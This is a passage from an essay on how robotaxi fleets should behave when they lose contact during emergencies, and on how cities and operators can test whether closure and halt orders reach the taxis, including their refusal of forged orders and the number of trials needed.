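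Both rules work because engineers had made the stopped state safe. If the column on Wuhan is right about the cause, the taxis there followed a similar rule on roads where stopping was dangerous. Such a rule, like permission that lapses, also lets anyone who can block the connection halt the fleet. The connection could also fail without an attacker. The power cut in San Francisco also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). An earthquake could do the same when ambulances most need clear roads.

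A draft mandatory standard in China, completed in June 2026, takes a better approach. According to 凤凰网科技, it requires the vehicle to handle the situation with its own systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that China had lifted its wider suspension of driverless taxi permits by late July.

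The plan should depend on how long the silence lasts. A one-minute gap is normal in a tunnel, so the taxi should carry on. After several minutes it should accept no new passengers, finish its trip if the route is clear, and park off the road. Each taxi could carry a list of suitable parking places, assigned so that the taxis do not all head for the same car park.

Orders that the taxi received before losing contact should stay in force. Suppose a block is closed until 15:00, the taxi loses contact at 14:30, and the dispatcher extends the closure at 14:50. The taxi cannot receive the extension. Under the rule for doubtful orders, it should keep avoiding the block after 15:00 if there is more than about a 5 per cent chance that the fire is still burning, because the detour does so little harm. Once it reconnects, it can fetch the current list.

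### Testing the whole channel

A paper co-written by the law professor Matthew Wansley argued in October 2025, two months before the San Francisco power cut, that officials should not wait for an emergency to find out whether operators can meet their obligations. Smart Cities Dive quoted the paper after the taxis stalled. In May 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) asked Waymo how it would protect riders during major disruptions, and in August it approved the company's updated safety plan. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains that the staff had to decide whether the plan met the commission's requirements. San Diego's transit agency had warned that stalled taxis could block its trolley tracks, but the staff ruled that this was outside the review.

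The operator and the city could measure how fast an order reaches a taxi by sending test orders to copies of the real software running a simulated fleet, and then to a few real taxis on a closed track. They can't learn this from a written plan. The test system needs its own keys so that no test order can work on the live fleet. Every drill message should also be clearly labeled, a lesson from Hawaii's false missile alert.

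| What the testers send | Correct response | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine orders, including some from a neighbouring county or over a backup network | The fleet obeys | False refusals, and the time until 99 per cent of taxis have acted |
| Forged orders, without valid proof of the sender | Refuse and report | False acceptances, and whether the warning reached anyone |
| Repeated orders, including after a restart | No second effect | False acceptances |
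| Out-of-scope orders, such as a closure that is too large for its issuer | Refuse, or refer to a person | False acceptances, and the time a person took to decide |
| An order that lifts a closure or a halt | Return to normal service | The time until 99 per cent of taxis have resumed |
| Nothing, because the testers cut the connection | Follow the local plan | Taxis that stop in traffic |

Testers need many trials to establish that an error is rare. If a fleet accepted 0.1 per cent of forged commands, the chance of it refusing 3,000 in a row would be about 5 per cent (0.999^3000), assuming the trials are independent. A fleet that does refuse 3,000 in a row therefore probably has a false acceptance rate below 0.1 per cent for the kinds of forgery tested, though an attacker who invents a new kind may succeed more often.

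False refusals need an even lower limit. For all 40 taxis near a fire to comply 99 times out of 100, each taxi's chance of refusing can be at most about 0.025 per cent. Showing this would take about 12,000 independent trials without a refusal. Sending 12 orders to 1,000 simulated taxis would produce that many results, but they would not be independent, because every taxi runs the same software. The testers should change the clocks, the network load and the issuers between orders.

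The testers should measure the time from when the dispatcher decides to send the order to when the taxi acts on it. If each system that handles the order records the time, they can see whether the delay came from the dispatcher, the operator or the network. They should also find out where the slowest 1 per cent of taxis to respond were, since those may be the ones beside the fire.

The test also has to include enough vehicles and run long enough. In San Francisco the requests did not become unmanageable until about five hours after the first signals failed, so a half-hour trial with 20 taxis would probably have gone well. Testers can measure side effects by counting stoppages, which the state defines as two minutes or more without being able to proceed unaided. They should compare the count with that of a normal day, because ordinary traffic also causes such stops.

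An override also works only if somebody sends it. In February 2026, riders in a station near Boston passed a man trapped at the foot of an escalator for more than 20 minutes without pressing the stop button, and he later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes, according to Perez. One rescue does not prove that the campaign worked, but it suggests a useful drill, in which testers give dispatchers a simulated fire without mentioning the taxis and record whether and how quickly they order a closure. Testers should also repeat the technical tests after every major software update or change of keys, because either could make the whole fleet refuse a genuine order.
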